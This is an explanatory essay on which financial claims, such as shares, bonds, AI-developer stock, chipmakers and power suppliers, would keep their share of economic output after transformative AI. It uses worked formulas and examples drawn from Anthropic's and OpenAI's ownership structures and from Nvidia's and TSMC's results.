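# Which assets would keep a claim on output after transformative AI

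## What it takes for an asset to keep its share of output

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has used the term since 2016. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser wrote that most people who encountered the definition thought it meant something much smaller. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history, and the industrial revolution changed them far more than the Black Death or the two world wars did. Economists have since made similarly strong assumptions. *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, describes a 2025 conference whose speakers had to assume that there would be millions of AI systems at or above the level of the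 best human minds in nearly every field of thought. Such AI matters to owners mainly because it could do most of the work that people are now paid to do.

After transformative AI, people would get less of their income from wages and more from ownership. A claim on output is a right, through ownership or contract, to part of what an economy produces. Company shares, government bonds, bank deposits and land titles are all such claims, but they entitle their holders to different things and depend on different people to honor them.

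### What shareholders and lenders can demand

Suppose a company sells $100 of goods in a year, spends $60 on wages and supplies, and owes its lenders $20 in interest. The lenders have a fixed claim, a right to a set sum. The shareholders have a residual claim, a right to whatever remains after everyone else is paid, which here is also $20. If sales and running costs both double, the lenders still receive $20, while the shareholders receive $60. If both halve, only $20 remains after running costs, so the lenders take all of it and the shareholders get nothing.

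Shares, which are a residual claim, have returned far more than government bonds over long periods, at least in the United States. Dimson, Marsh and Staunton (2026), in *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026*, calculate that a dollar invested in American shares at the start of 1900 had grown to $124,854 in nominal terms by the end of 2025, against $284 for a dollar in long-term government bonds. Prices rose 38-fold over the same years, so the values adjusted for inflation were about $3,296 and $7.50.

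A shareholder's fraction of a company can also shrink through dilution, even if they sell nothing. Someone who owns 10 of a company's 100 shares owns 10% of it. If the company then issues 25 new shares to other people, the same 10 shares are 8% of the total. The old shares now receive a smaller fraction of each future profit, though the holder is not necessarily poorer, since the company may use the new money well.

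In economics, rent is income that an owner earns because an asset is scarce and its supply cannot readily grow. Land is the usual example. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on who would own a fully automated economy, describe a few people who own every oasis in a desert. They earn a great deal while water is scarce. If they all dig new oases, they have more water to sell, but its price falls so far that they earn less in total. An owner's income from rent therefore depends on how long the scarcity lasts.

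Few investors hold any asset without a counterparty, which is a person or institution that must meet its obligations for the investor to get paid. Examples include the borrower who issued a bond, the bank that holds a deposit, and the broker or custodian that keeps an investor's shares.

### Getting richer while owning less

Savers may want to keep their purchasing power, so that their savings still buy at least what they buy today. Or they may want to keep their share of output, so that the value of their holding, divided by the economy's total annual output, stays at least as high as it is now. Arguments about AI and wealth often confuse these two aims. Trammell and Patel make the same distinction between "your absolute future budget" and "your place in the future distribution".

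Even without AI, an asset can gain purchasing power while its share of output falls. A dollar kept in US Treasury bills, short-term loans to the government, grew to only $1.80 after inflation between 1900 and 2025, according to figures from Dimson and colleagues. *Earnings Growth* (Bernstein and Arnott, 2003) reports that American output grew by 3.3% a year in the twentieth century, a rate that multiplies output about 26 times in a hundred years. A family that kept reinvesting in bills could buy nearly twice as much by the end, but its share of output had fallen by more than nine-tenths.

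For food, medicine and ordinary comfort, purchasing power matters most. The share of output matters when buyers compete for something whose supply does not grow with the economy, such as the world's most beautiful beach (Trammell and Patel's example) or, more seriously, influence over what the economy is used for. Not everyone can increase their share at once. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households that save to command more of the future AI labor. Each household has reason to save more, but when all of them do, their relative gains cancel out.

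How much of a share survives depends on three rates:

share after T years = share today × [(1 + r)(1 − c)/(1 + g)]^T

Here r is the holding's annual real return after tax, c is the fraction of the holding that its owner spends each year, and g is the annual growth of total output. The numerator gives the holding's growth over one year, and the denominator gives the economy's. Raising the result to the power T extends the calculation to T years, assuming for simplicity that the rates stay constant.

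Suppose an owner has a holding worth $1 million in an economy that produces $1 trillion a year, so the holding equals one millionth of output. For ten years, output grows by 20% a year (g = 0.20), the holding earns 5% a year (r = 0.05), and the owner spends nothing (c = 0). The holding grows by a factor of 1.05^10, or 1.63, while output grows by a factor of 1.20^10, or 6.19. The owner is 63% richer, but the holding's share of output has fallen to (1.05/1.20)^10 = 0.875^10, or about 26%, of what it was.

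Spending makes an owner's share of output shrink faster. American law typically requires foundations to spend at least 5% of their assets a year, as Trammell and Patel note. After ten years of spending 5% a year under the same conditions, an owner would have about 2% less purchasing power and 16% of their earlier share. Keeping the whole share while spending 5% would take a return of about 26% a year.

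Interest rates would probably rise if output grew by 20%, so the example of savings earning 5% best fits someone who locked in a rate beforehand.

### Why owners may receive more of what is produced

In the past, machines and workers have mostly needed each other. In Trammell and Patel's illustration, a third hammer adds little for a person with two hands, so as hammers accumulate, each one earns less and hands become more valuable. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input to production can replace another. When it is below 1, the inputs replace each other poorly, and accumulating capital lowers the share of income that goes to its owners. Most estimates for capital and labor are below 1, and the owners' share of income in developed countries has stayed between 20% and 40% for most of the period on record. Machines that can do the work themselves would push the elasticity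 above 1. Additional machines would then be useful without additional workers, and the owners' share would rise as machines accumulated.

The Yale economist Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, argues that once computers can do every task on which growth depends, nobody will pay a worker more than the cost of the computing power that would do the same job. Wages stay above zero and on average exceed their level before such AI, but computing power grows faster than the number of people, so labor's share of output falls toward zero. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts that it would fall that far. Capital owners' share could rise to 70% or 80% and stop there, Albrecht argues, because reaching 100% requires new machines to earn more than savers demand, after depreciation, however many machines already exist. In either case, ownership would matter more. American workers'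 share was at a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, after decades between 60% and 65%, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). AI is unlikely to have caused most of that decline, since Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve governor whose speech Reuters covered, saw "relatively little displacement" of workers so far.

### Five ways a claim can fail

An individual owner's share of output can shrink even if owners as a group receive a larger share. If owners now receive a little under half of American output, a rise to 100% would roughly double their combined share, and this could happen only once. The holder in the worked example loses an eighth of their remaining share every year, which would cancel a doubling in a little over five years. An owner's share therefore depends a good deal on which asset they hold and what can go wrong with it.

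The asset may earn less because competitors enter, customers leave, or a better machine makes the old one worthless. Albrecht suggests that a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs AI, might lose 5% of its value a year to physical wear and another 20% to 30% because newer models outperform it. Whole industries can decline too. Dimson and colleagues find that about 80% of the value of listed American companies in 1900 was in industries that are now small or extinct. Investors in a declining industry can still do well. Railroads shrank from 63% of the American market to under 1%, but railroad shares beat the market as a whole over that period.

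Existing shareholders may lose part of their share of output when their company issues new shares to others, or when growth happens in new firms they do not own. Bernstein and Arnott found that American dividends per share grew by only 0.6% a year in real terms from 1900 to 2000, while output grew by 3.3%. Someone who spent every dividend and never bought another share would have ended the century with about 7% of their original share of output. Total corporate profits kept pace with the economy, at least from 1929, when the profit series begins, but the number of shares grew more than fivefold between 1926 and 2001. Bernstein and Arnott also warned that rapid technical change could make dilution worse, because obsolescence destroys the value of old equipment, and replacing it takes capital from new shareholders.

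A state may take part of the claim by taxing income or wealth, requiring companies to hand over shares, or expropriating private property, with or without compensation. A yearly tax on returns lowers r in the formula, so its effect compounds, while the effect of a single seizure does not. A one-time seizure of 20% of a holding does less damage than two years of the lag in the worked example. The pressure to tax would probably be strongest where owners do best. Trammell and Patel favor markets and growth, yet they conclude that a steep progressive tax on capital would be close to the only way to contain inequality after full automation.

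An intermediary or a currency may fail even while the underlying business thrives. A broker can go bankrupt with its clients' records in disorder, and a bank can close. Currencies usually fail more slowly. The United States has had one of the lowest inflation rates in the world since 1900, yet a dollar bill from that year now buys less than 3% of what it did then.

Finally, an owner's title might not be enforced. A share certificate is useful because a registrar records it, a court will uphold it and the police will act on the court's order. Some people doubt that this would continue once AI systems do most of that work. The formula helps less here because the loss is closer to all or nothing. It gives the share an owner keeps if the claim survives, so a one-in-five chance of losing the claim reduces the expected share by a fifth.

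### The scenarios

No asset resists all five equally well in every future. How well an asset resists them depends mostly on how fast output grows, how many firms earn the profits, and whether institutions keep working.

A claim keeps its share of output only if it grows as fast as output does. RAND, a research organization, contrasts a "Tool World", where specialized AI systems make people more productive, with an "Agent World", where AI agents do tasks at least as well as people and can copy themselves. Output could grow very fast in an Agent World. Using a standard growth model, the economist Cunningham (2026) found that if the number of AI workers doubles every year, output also roughly doubles every year once capital catches up. The table applies the formula to a holding with a 5% real return at three rates of output growth.

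| Yearly growth of output | Share kept after 10 years, spending nothing | Share kept after 10 years, spending 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3% (US average, 1900–2000) | 118% | 70% |
| 20% | 26% | 16% |
| 100% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

In the slow case, the saver's share of output rises. In the fastest case, whether the saver keeps that share depends almost entirely on whether the return r rises along with the growth rate g. That is far more plausible for a residual claim on the growing businesses than for a sum fixed in advance.

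Barr described two paths, which differ in how many firms profit from AI. Many companies might sell it, making it a cheap commodity, as happened with the internet, and the gains would then spread to the businesses and households that use it. Or a handful of winning companies might keep the gains. Economists at the 2025 conference found reasons for both. Agrawal and colleagues summarize one chapter arguing that high fixed costs and advantages in data push AI toward concentration, and another arguing that large companies lose their edge once any startup can rent genius-level AI. A broadly diversified investor does tolerably on either path, provided they can buy shares in the winners, while someone who owns a single AI developer is betting both that a few companies will keep the gains and that they picked the right one.

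When institutions are stable, courts uphold contracts, taxes change through legislation that owners can anticipate, and money keeps most of its value from year to year. If those institutions break down, owners may keep only what they can defend or move. The three conditions also affect one another. Very fast growth would give courts and legislatures less time to adapt. If one company earned most of the profits, its shares would be the best asset to own as long as governments left them alone, but each year of success would give governments more reason to intervene.

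## Shares in an AI developer, with Anthropic and OpenAI as examples

An AI developer trains AI models and sells access to them. If a few companies end up earning most of the income from transformative AI, developers are the obvious candidates, and their shares are the most direct claim on that income. Until late 2026 the public could buy few such shares, because the leading developers were privately held or were parts of much larger companies, such as Google.

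Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The public bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, and seven technology companies bought another 313 million at the same price (Anthropic, 2026). Buyers paid $119.5 billion in all. The shares ended their first day just above $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). They fell as low as $73.85 the following week (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026), but closed at $119.68 in early December (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise*, 2026). Because the price rose by 60% in about a week, it is weak evidence of what the company will eventually earn.

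Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at $83 a share, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). That is a little over 1% of the roughly $120 trillion the world produces each year. If output grew tenfold, Anthropic would have to be worth about $15 trillion for its owners' holdings to keep the same value relative to world output, even if it never issued new shares.

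### What a buyer of Anthropic shares owns

American companies must file a registration statement before they sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, describes five classes of stock, of which the public can buy only Class A. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed a week later, left the terms of the stock essentially unchanged.

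| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders, other investors | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all Class A holders |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires them |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects a majority of the board |
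| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters |

A Class A share in Anthropic is a residual claim, with the same claim on profits as a share held by Amazon or Google, but it brings almost no influence. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. The seven founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, together roughly 9% of the company, but their single Class F share outvotes everyone else, and issuing more stock cannot dilute its voting power. If the founders cannot reach a majority among themselves, the Class F votes are cast in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The Class F share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

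The founders do not control the whole board, because the general vote elects only three of the seven directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic created the trust to keep the company to its public purpose. The trustees choose their own successors and are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, and expects the trust to take over once enough founders leave. In either case, public shareholders cannot replace the board.

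Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. In practice this duty gives directors more freedom than it takes away, because Delaware's statute lets only shareholders with a large enough holding sue over the balance and protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision. The company must also report periodically on how it has served the people it affects. So far its disclosures describe effort more than results, according to Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*.

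These terms would matter far more for a company that earned several percent of world output than for an ordinary software company. Its board could lawfully cut prices, give the product to poor countries or spend heavily on safety research, and shareholders who objected would have known the terms when they bought. Anthropic does not expect to pay dividends soon (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's IPO filing confirms no dividends for investors*, 2026). That is common among fast-growing companies, and shareholders can still profit by selling their shares. But the price buyers will pay ultimately depends on whether they expect the company to pay its owners one day, and Class A holders cannot make it do so.

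There are still reasons to expect shareholders to be paid. The founders' wealth is largely in Class A shares, and although each has pledged to give away 80% of it, the recipients will want those shares to be worth something. Anthropic will probably need investors again. Weak voting rights also have not hurt buyers of technology shares in the past. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that technology companies that went public with more than one share class since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. However, none of those companies had a trust with a mandate to weigh humanity's interests against the company's, or enough income for it to matter to humanity whether shareholders were paid.

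### What Anthropic must pay before its shareholders

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the amended filing that by early November Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases over roughly two decades, nearly all for computing. About $70.7 billion of its commitments falls due in the year after September 30, according to Zinner's account of the final prospectus. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, which would be $68 billion over a full year. If sales stopped growing, the year's commitments would slightly exceed revenue. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sale, and Mowshowitz counted $131 billion in cash already on hand in October. Even so, the commitments magnify shareholders' gains and losses, much as interest on debt does, because they stay the same when sales rise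 or fall.

Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also its lenders. Broadcom, which leases it chips, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent, at 9% interest in normal conditions, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of paying it in cash, so a dollar of rent deferred for five years becomes about $1.56. In an economy growing by 20% a year, the debt would shrink by more than a third relative to output over those five years, even though the interest looks expensive today. The difference would go to shareholders.

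Anthropic also borrowed through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares on agreed terms. In the first half of 2026, the company had an operating loss of $0.7 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion. Mowshowitz attributes most of the gap to the rising value of the shares that noteholders would receive. If someone lends $10 in exchange for the right to one share, and the share rises to $83, accountants record the $73 increase in what the company owes as a loss, although no cash leaves the company. The cost to other shareholders is that the lender gets an $83 share for $10, although $10 may have been a fair price when the two sides agreed on it. Amazon's notes converted when Anthropic went public, and Amazon now owns about 14.6% of the company, according to Zinner.

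An AI developer could also have to pay damages before its shareholders receive anything. Anthropic warns in its S-1 of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It adds that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Shareholders have limited liability, so they could lose everything they paid for their shares but would not owe any damages the company couldn't pay.

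### When dilution is a loss

A developer that needs this much computing will probably keep selling shares. If it increases the number of shares by 10% every year for ten years, an existing shareholder who buys none of the new shares ends with 1/1.10^10, or about 39%, of their original fraction of the company. The company also receives what the new shareholders pay, so the value of the existing shareholder's stake need not fall by 61%.

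Let V be the value of the company before it issues shares, N the number of existing shares, n the number of new ones and p the price at which it sells them. Let k be the value that the company creates with each dollar it raises. Then:

value per share afterward = (V + k × n × p)/(N + n)

When a company issues new shares, the value per share stays the same if the company turns the money from each new share into something worth as much as a share was beforehand. Existing shareholders lose only if the result is worth less, because the company sold the shares too cheaply or did too little with the money. Take a company worth $100 with 100 shares. If it sells 10 new shares at $1 and invests the $10 in something worth $10, it is worth $110 and each of its 110 shares is still worth $1. If it sells them at 50 cents and invests the $5 in something worth $5, it is worth $105 and each share is worth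 about 95 cents.

The next table repeats such a sale every year for ten years, with everything else held constant.

| Yearly sale of 10% new shares | Fraction of the company kept | Value per share, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| At full value, money creates equal value | 39% | 100% |
| At half of full value, money creates equal value | 39% | 63% |
| At full value, half of the money wasted | 39% | 63% |
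| At full value, all of the money wasted | 39% | 39% |
| At full value, money creates twice its value | 39% | 239% |

The owner's fraction is the same in every row. Only when the company wastes all the money does the loss equal the dilution.

Anthropic's recent history looks more like the last row than the fourth. In May 2026 it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, which gave the new investors about 6.7% of the company. The November sale gave new investors nearly 8%. Someone who owned 1% before May and bought no more shares would own about 0.86% after the listing, leaving aside notes and employee shares. That is faster dilution than 10% a year, but the value of the holding would have risen from $9 billion to about $13 billion.

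The November sale may still have been too cheap. If the shares were already worth $119.68, selling 1.4 billion new ones at $83 would have cost existing shareholders about 2.5% of the value of their holdings. Employee options create new shares at much lower prices. *SEC Form 4* (Rao, 2026) shows that Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, bought 830,000 shares for $1.299 each on November 27 and sold them for about $90 to $92. The company received about $1.1 million for shares worth $75 million. Whether the other shareholders lost money depends on the value of the work the options paid for.

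Dilution makes it harder for a shareholder to keep a share of output. If output grows by 20% a year and the number of shares grows by 10%, the company's total value has to grow by 32% a year (1.20 × 1.10 = 1.32) for an existing holder's stake to grow as fast as output.

### OpenAI's limit on what investors could earn

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, once planned for the possibility that an AI developer would earn an enormous fraction of world output. It began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a company to raise money in 2019. In *OpenAI LP*, OpenAI (2019) announced that first-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and that it expected lower multiples for later rounds. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. A first-round investor who contributed $10 million could therefore receive at most $1 billion in total, however much the company earned.

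OpenAI did not promise even that much in its operating agreement, the contract between the company and its investors. It advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", reserved the right to reinvest all of its cash, and warned that it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, was OpenAI's term for highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The warning could mean that AGI would make goods so plentiful that money mattered less, though money would still matter for scarce things such as land or influence. It could also mean that the institutions that make money useful might not survive.

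The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had decided to raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025. If the economy grew by less than 20% a year, the cap would eventually stop limiting anyone's share of output.

In October 2025 OpenAI removed the caps by reorganizing its business as a public benefit corporation with ordinary stock. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26%, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. The foundation also received a warrant, which gives it a right to additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. It appoints the company's board. In a letter about the plan that May, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the caps had made sense when it looked as if there might be "one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with "many great AGI companies". OpenAI has not listed its shares. According to EconoTimes,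 it has lowered its target for a private valuation to $1.25 trillion.

Suppose a developer earned $12 trillion a year, 10% of today's world output, and paid all of it to its owners. An early investor who put in $10 million and held a 0.1% stake after all dilution would receive very different amounts under the three arrangements.

| Arrangement | The investor receives | The foundation or public fund receives |
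|---|---|---|
| OpenAI with the 2019 cap | $1 billion in total, reached after one month | Nearly everything, once all investors reach their caps |
| OpenAI after October 2025, at 26% | $12 billion a year | About $3.1 trillion a year |
| Anthropic | $12 billion a year | About $0.6 trillion a year |

Anthropic's figure is based on the Class N shares (a little under 5% of the company) that it placed in its Public Benefit Fund, and excludes the founders' pledges. The calculation assumes that the foundation's and the fund's stakes are not diluted further, and that each company's board pays out the profits, which neither company has promised.

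A cap on returns of 100 times the purchase price would take more from people who bought before the company was valuable than from people who buy at today's prices. At the offering price, $10 million bought one part in 150,000 of Anthropic. If Anthropic made $12 trillion a year, that stake would earn $80 million a year, or about $31 million after ten years of 10% annual dilution. Even without dilution, it would take more than twelve years at that rate to earn 100 times the purchase price.

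### How much of the gain developers keep

A company can transform the economy without earning much of what it adds, because competition passes the benefits on to customers. The best-known estimate of how much innovators keep comes from the economist William Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), which treats innovation as a cut in production costs. The innovator keeps part of the saving as profit above the normal return on capital, then gradually loses that profit as rivals copy the idea and prices fall. Using data on productivity, costs and profits in US nonfarm businesses from 1948 to 2001, Nordhaus estimated that innovators at first kept about 7% of the saving. He judged that this extra profit then faded by about 20% a year, and concluded that innovators captured about 2.2% of the total value of innovation.

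A discount rate, which converts future money into its value today, links these numbers. Suppose an invention permanently saves society $1 a year. At a discount rate of 9%, the saving is worth about $11 today (1/0.09). The innovator's share starts at 7 cents a year and shrinks by 20% a year, so it is worth about 24 cents today (0.07/(0.09 + 0.20)). Dividing 24 cents by $11 gives 2.2%.

The 2.2% estimate is an average over half a century, and it includes many small improvements that nobody could protect. Some innovators kept far more. Even at 2.2%, developers would share about $2.6 trillion a year if AI added another $120 trillion a year to world output. But the estimate is hard to reconcile with developers receiving most of what their machines produce.

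Early evidence suggests that AI developers also capture only a small share of the value they create. Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated in the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that Americans had gained about $97 billion of value from generative AI in 2024, beyond what they paid for it. The main developers' American revenue from generative AI was about $7 billion, and their profit was smaller. The $97 billion estimate is imprecise because it relies on asking people how much they would have to be paid to give up the tools for a month.

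Prices have also fallen much faster than in Nordhaus's data. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of answering a question on a PhD-level science test with 75% accuracy fell from about 30 cents in January 2025 to about 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. If a developer's extra profit on a given ability faded that quickly, it would keep about 0.2% of the value by Nordhaus's arithmetic, instead of 2.2%.

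That is probably too pessimistic. A developer's own costs fall along with its prices, so its margin need not shrink at the same rate, and customers move on to better models instead of buying last year's for less. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 12 times that of a year earlier, despite the fall in prices. That growth is evidence of demand, but it doesn't show that the company can keep the proceeds as profit. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, about 8% of revenue, and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The company blamed the loss mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

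Open-weight models also limit prices. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run them without paying the developer. The best ones, mostly Chinese, trail the leading closed models by some months. For any task that an open-weight model can do well enough, a closed developer cannot charge much more than the cost of computing. It can charge a premium only for greater capability, convenience or trust. This is close to the cheap-commodity path that Barr described, in which the businesses and households using AI receive most of the gains.

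### Whether one developer could stay ahead

All of this assumes that rivals catch up, which they might not if AI can do the research that improves AI. The developer with the best model would then also have the best researchers, and could use them to build a better model before anyone else. Mowshowitz describes this loop as Anthropic's core business plan and notes the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this loop. Rijo reports that Anthropic wrote in the November amendment that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI.

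Self-improvement makes a lead more valuable without necessarily making it longer. If two developers follow the same path and one starts six months later, it stays six months behind however fast progress becomes. At the pace Epoch AI measured, the cost of offering a given ability falls about 3.6-fold in six months, so a six-month lead gives a developer that much of a cost advantage over its rival. If AI research made progress four times as fast, six months would contain two years of today's progress, and the cost advantage would be 169-fold, so few customers would stay with the developer that is behind.

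The leader could also pull further ahead by spending its profits on more computing power or by keeping its best models for its own research. But followers can hire the leader's staff, train on its models' answers, avoid repeating its failed experiments, and use AI researchers of their own. If progress depends more on building chips and power plants than on ideas, producing ideas faster will help the leader less. The evidence so far fits a close race better than one company pulling away. Anthropic's sales growth slowed in the third quarter, and Mowshowitz thinks it struggled then relative to OpenAI and others.

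A buyer of one developer's shares could keep the same share of output without the company taking over the economy. Suppose output grows tenfold while dilution cuts the buyer's stake to 39% of its original size. Anthropic, worth 1.25% of annual output at its listing, would then have to be worth about 3.2% for the buyer to keep the same share of output. If the company has only a one-in-ten chance of winning, and is worth nothing otherwise, it would have to be worth about 32% of annual output after a win to preserve the buyer's share on average. At 20 times yearly profit, this means earning 1.6% of output. By Nordhaus's ratio, innovators as a group would earn about 2% of output, since nine-tenths of output would be new. The winner would therefore need most of what all AI innovators earned, including chipmakers, and a government might demand a share of profits that large.

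## Shares in chipmakers, data centers and power suppliers

So far, AI's suppliers have earned much more than its developers. In November, Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that train and run AI models, reported an operating profit of $77.5 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to October 25, 2026. Anthropic had an operating loss in nearly the same period. An investor who cannot tell which developer will win might prefer to own shares in the suppliers that all of them have to pay.

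### What Nvidia's shareholders own

Nvidia's common stock is an ordinary residual claim with one vote per share, and it already pays cash. The company returned $28.1 billion to shareholders during the quarter, mostly by buying back shares. Buybacks reverse dilution by making each remaining share a larger fraction of the company. According to Nvidia's filing for the period to July 26, it bought back 203 million shares in six months, a little under 1% of the total, though new shares for employees offset part of that.

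Nvidia closed at $164.50 on November 23, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Surges 31% as Jensen Huang Returns as CEO on November 23* (2026). That made the company worth about $4 trillion, which is 3.3% of annual world output but only about 15 times Nvidia's yearly profit at the latest quarterly rate. That multiple is low for a company whose revenue had doubled in a year, so investors evidently doubt that the profits will last.

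One reason for doubt is that Nvidia depends on a few buyers. The largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion, or 52%, of its revenue in the third quarter of fiscal 2027, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Three direct customers together provided 44% of revenue in the first half of the fiscal year. Some direct customers only assemble servers for other companies, so these figures do not show exactly who the final buyers are.

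Nvidia's share price also moves for reasons unrelated to computing. It closed at $125.53 on November 20, after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned and Reuters reported that regulators were examining possible accounting issues. *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe* (Ma, 2026) put the loss of market value since October at about $2.7 trillion, despite record earnings. The next trading day, the board reinstated Huang and the shares rose 31%.

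### Why the owner of a bottleneck earns rent

The case for owning suppliers depends on scarcity. Suppose customers will pay $20,000 a year to use one AI chip. Making the chip costs $8,000 per year of use, and providing a site with power costs $2,000, where both figures include a normal profit. Each running chip then brings in $10,000 a year more than it costs.

If factories can make 8 million chips and there are powered sites for 10 million, site owners compete for chips and can charge little more than $2,000. Chipmakers can charge up to $18,000 and keep the whole surplus. If there are 10 million chips and sites for 8 million, competing chipmakers must cut their prices toward $8,000, and site owners can charge up to $12,000. A chipmaker without close rivals could still bargain for part of the surplus.

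High rent gives other companies a reason to expand supply or find a substitute. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and Anthropic leases chips from Broadcom. But TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, also makes most of the rival chips. A good substitute for Nvidia's chips could therefore end Nvidia's rent without reducing TSMC's.

Nvidia has tried to protect its position by reserving supplies, mainly memory and manufacturing capacity. Its supply commitments rose from $119 billion in the spring to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Suppliers may already be taking more of the surplus. Nvidia's gross margin, the fraction of revenue left after the direct costs of its products, was 74.8% in the latest quarter, but the company expects 71% to 72% in the next one. On expected revenue of $130 billion, that drop would reduce gross profit by about $4 billion.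 Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, links a planned change in Nvidia's pricing to rising costs.

TSMC reported a gross margin of 59.5% for the third quarter of 2025 and 67.7% for the second quarter of 2026. The margin slipped the following quarter as TSMC shipped more chips made with its newest process, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026).

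An indispensable supplier does not always earn the highest margin. ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Its gross margin was 54.0% in ASML's *Q2 2026 financial results* (2026), well below Nvidia's. ASML sells to a few large manufacturers that it will need for decades, which probably discourages it from charging as much as it could in a shortage.

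### How fast each layer can expand

Rent should last longest where supply grows most slowly. Chip companies' recent sales give a rough ranking of supply growth, although they reflect higher prices as well as larger volumes. Nvidia expects revenue to grow about 75% in its next fiscal year (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds*, 2026). TSMC's revenue in dollars rose 41% in the year to the third quarter (Nordqvist, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*, 2026). TSMC plans capital spending of $60 billion to $64 billion for the year, up from about $41 billion in 2025 (S&P Global, 2026).

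| Layer | Recent rate of expansion | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia's revenue up 103% in a year | Memory and manufacturing capacity |
| Fabrication | TSMC's revenue up 41% in a year | Two years or more to build and equip a plant |
| Lithography machines | ASML's sales up about 21% in a year | Thousands of specialized suppliers |
| Grid connections | Waits of up to seven years for large sites in northern Virginia, as of 2024 | Permits, transformers and power lines |
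| Generation | US output up 2% to 3% in 2025 | Permits and a shortage of gas turbines |

AI-led demand exceeds ASML's planned capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to a later headline in Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q3 2025 Investor Call earnings summary*. In late 2025, though, ASML expected revenue of €44 billion to €60 billion in 2030, which would mean growth of only about 6% to 13% a year.

Data centers can outbid other customers for electricity, which looks like the tightest limit on their growth. They used only about 4% of American electricity in 2023, so they can grow much faster than total generation. An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, needs about 1.4 kilowatts including its server and cooling, which costs roughly $1,000 a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Data centers could afford to pay three times that price, because the bill would still be only about $3,000 for a chip that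 rents for $20,000 a year.

Some power plant owners have already earned scarcity rent. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states, pays plants to be available when demand peaks. The price it pays rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $269.92 for 2025–26. For 2026–27 it reached $329.17, the cap PJM had agreed with Pennsylvania's governor. PJM calculated that it would have been about $389 without the cap. Regulated utilities gain less from shortages because state commissions set their prices to cover costs and a permitted return.

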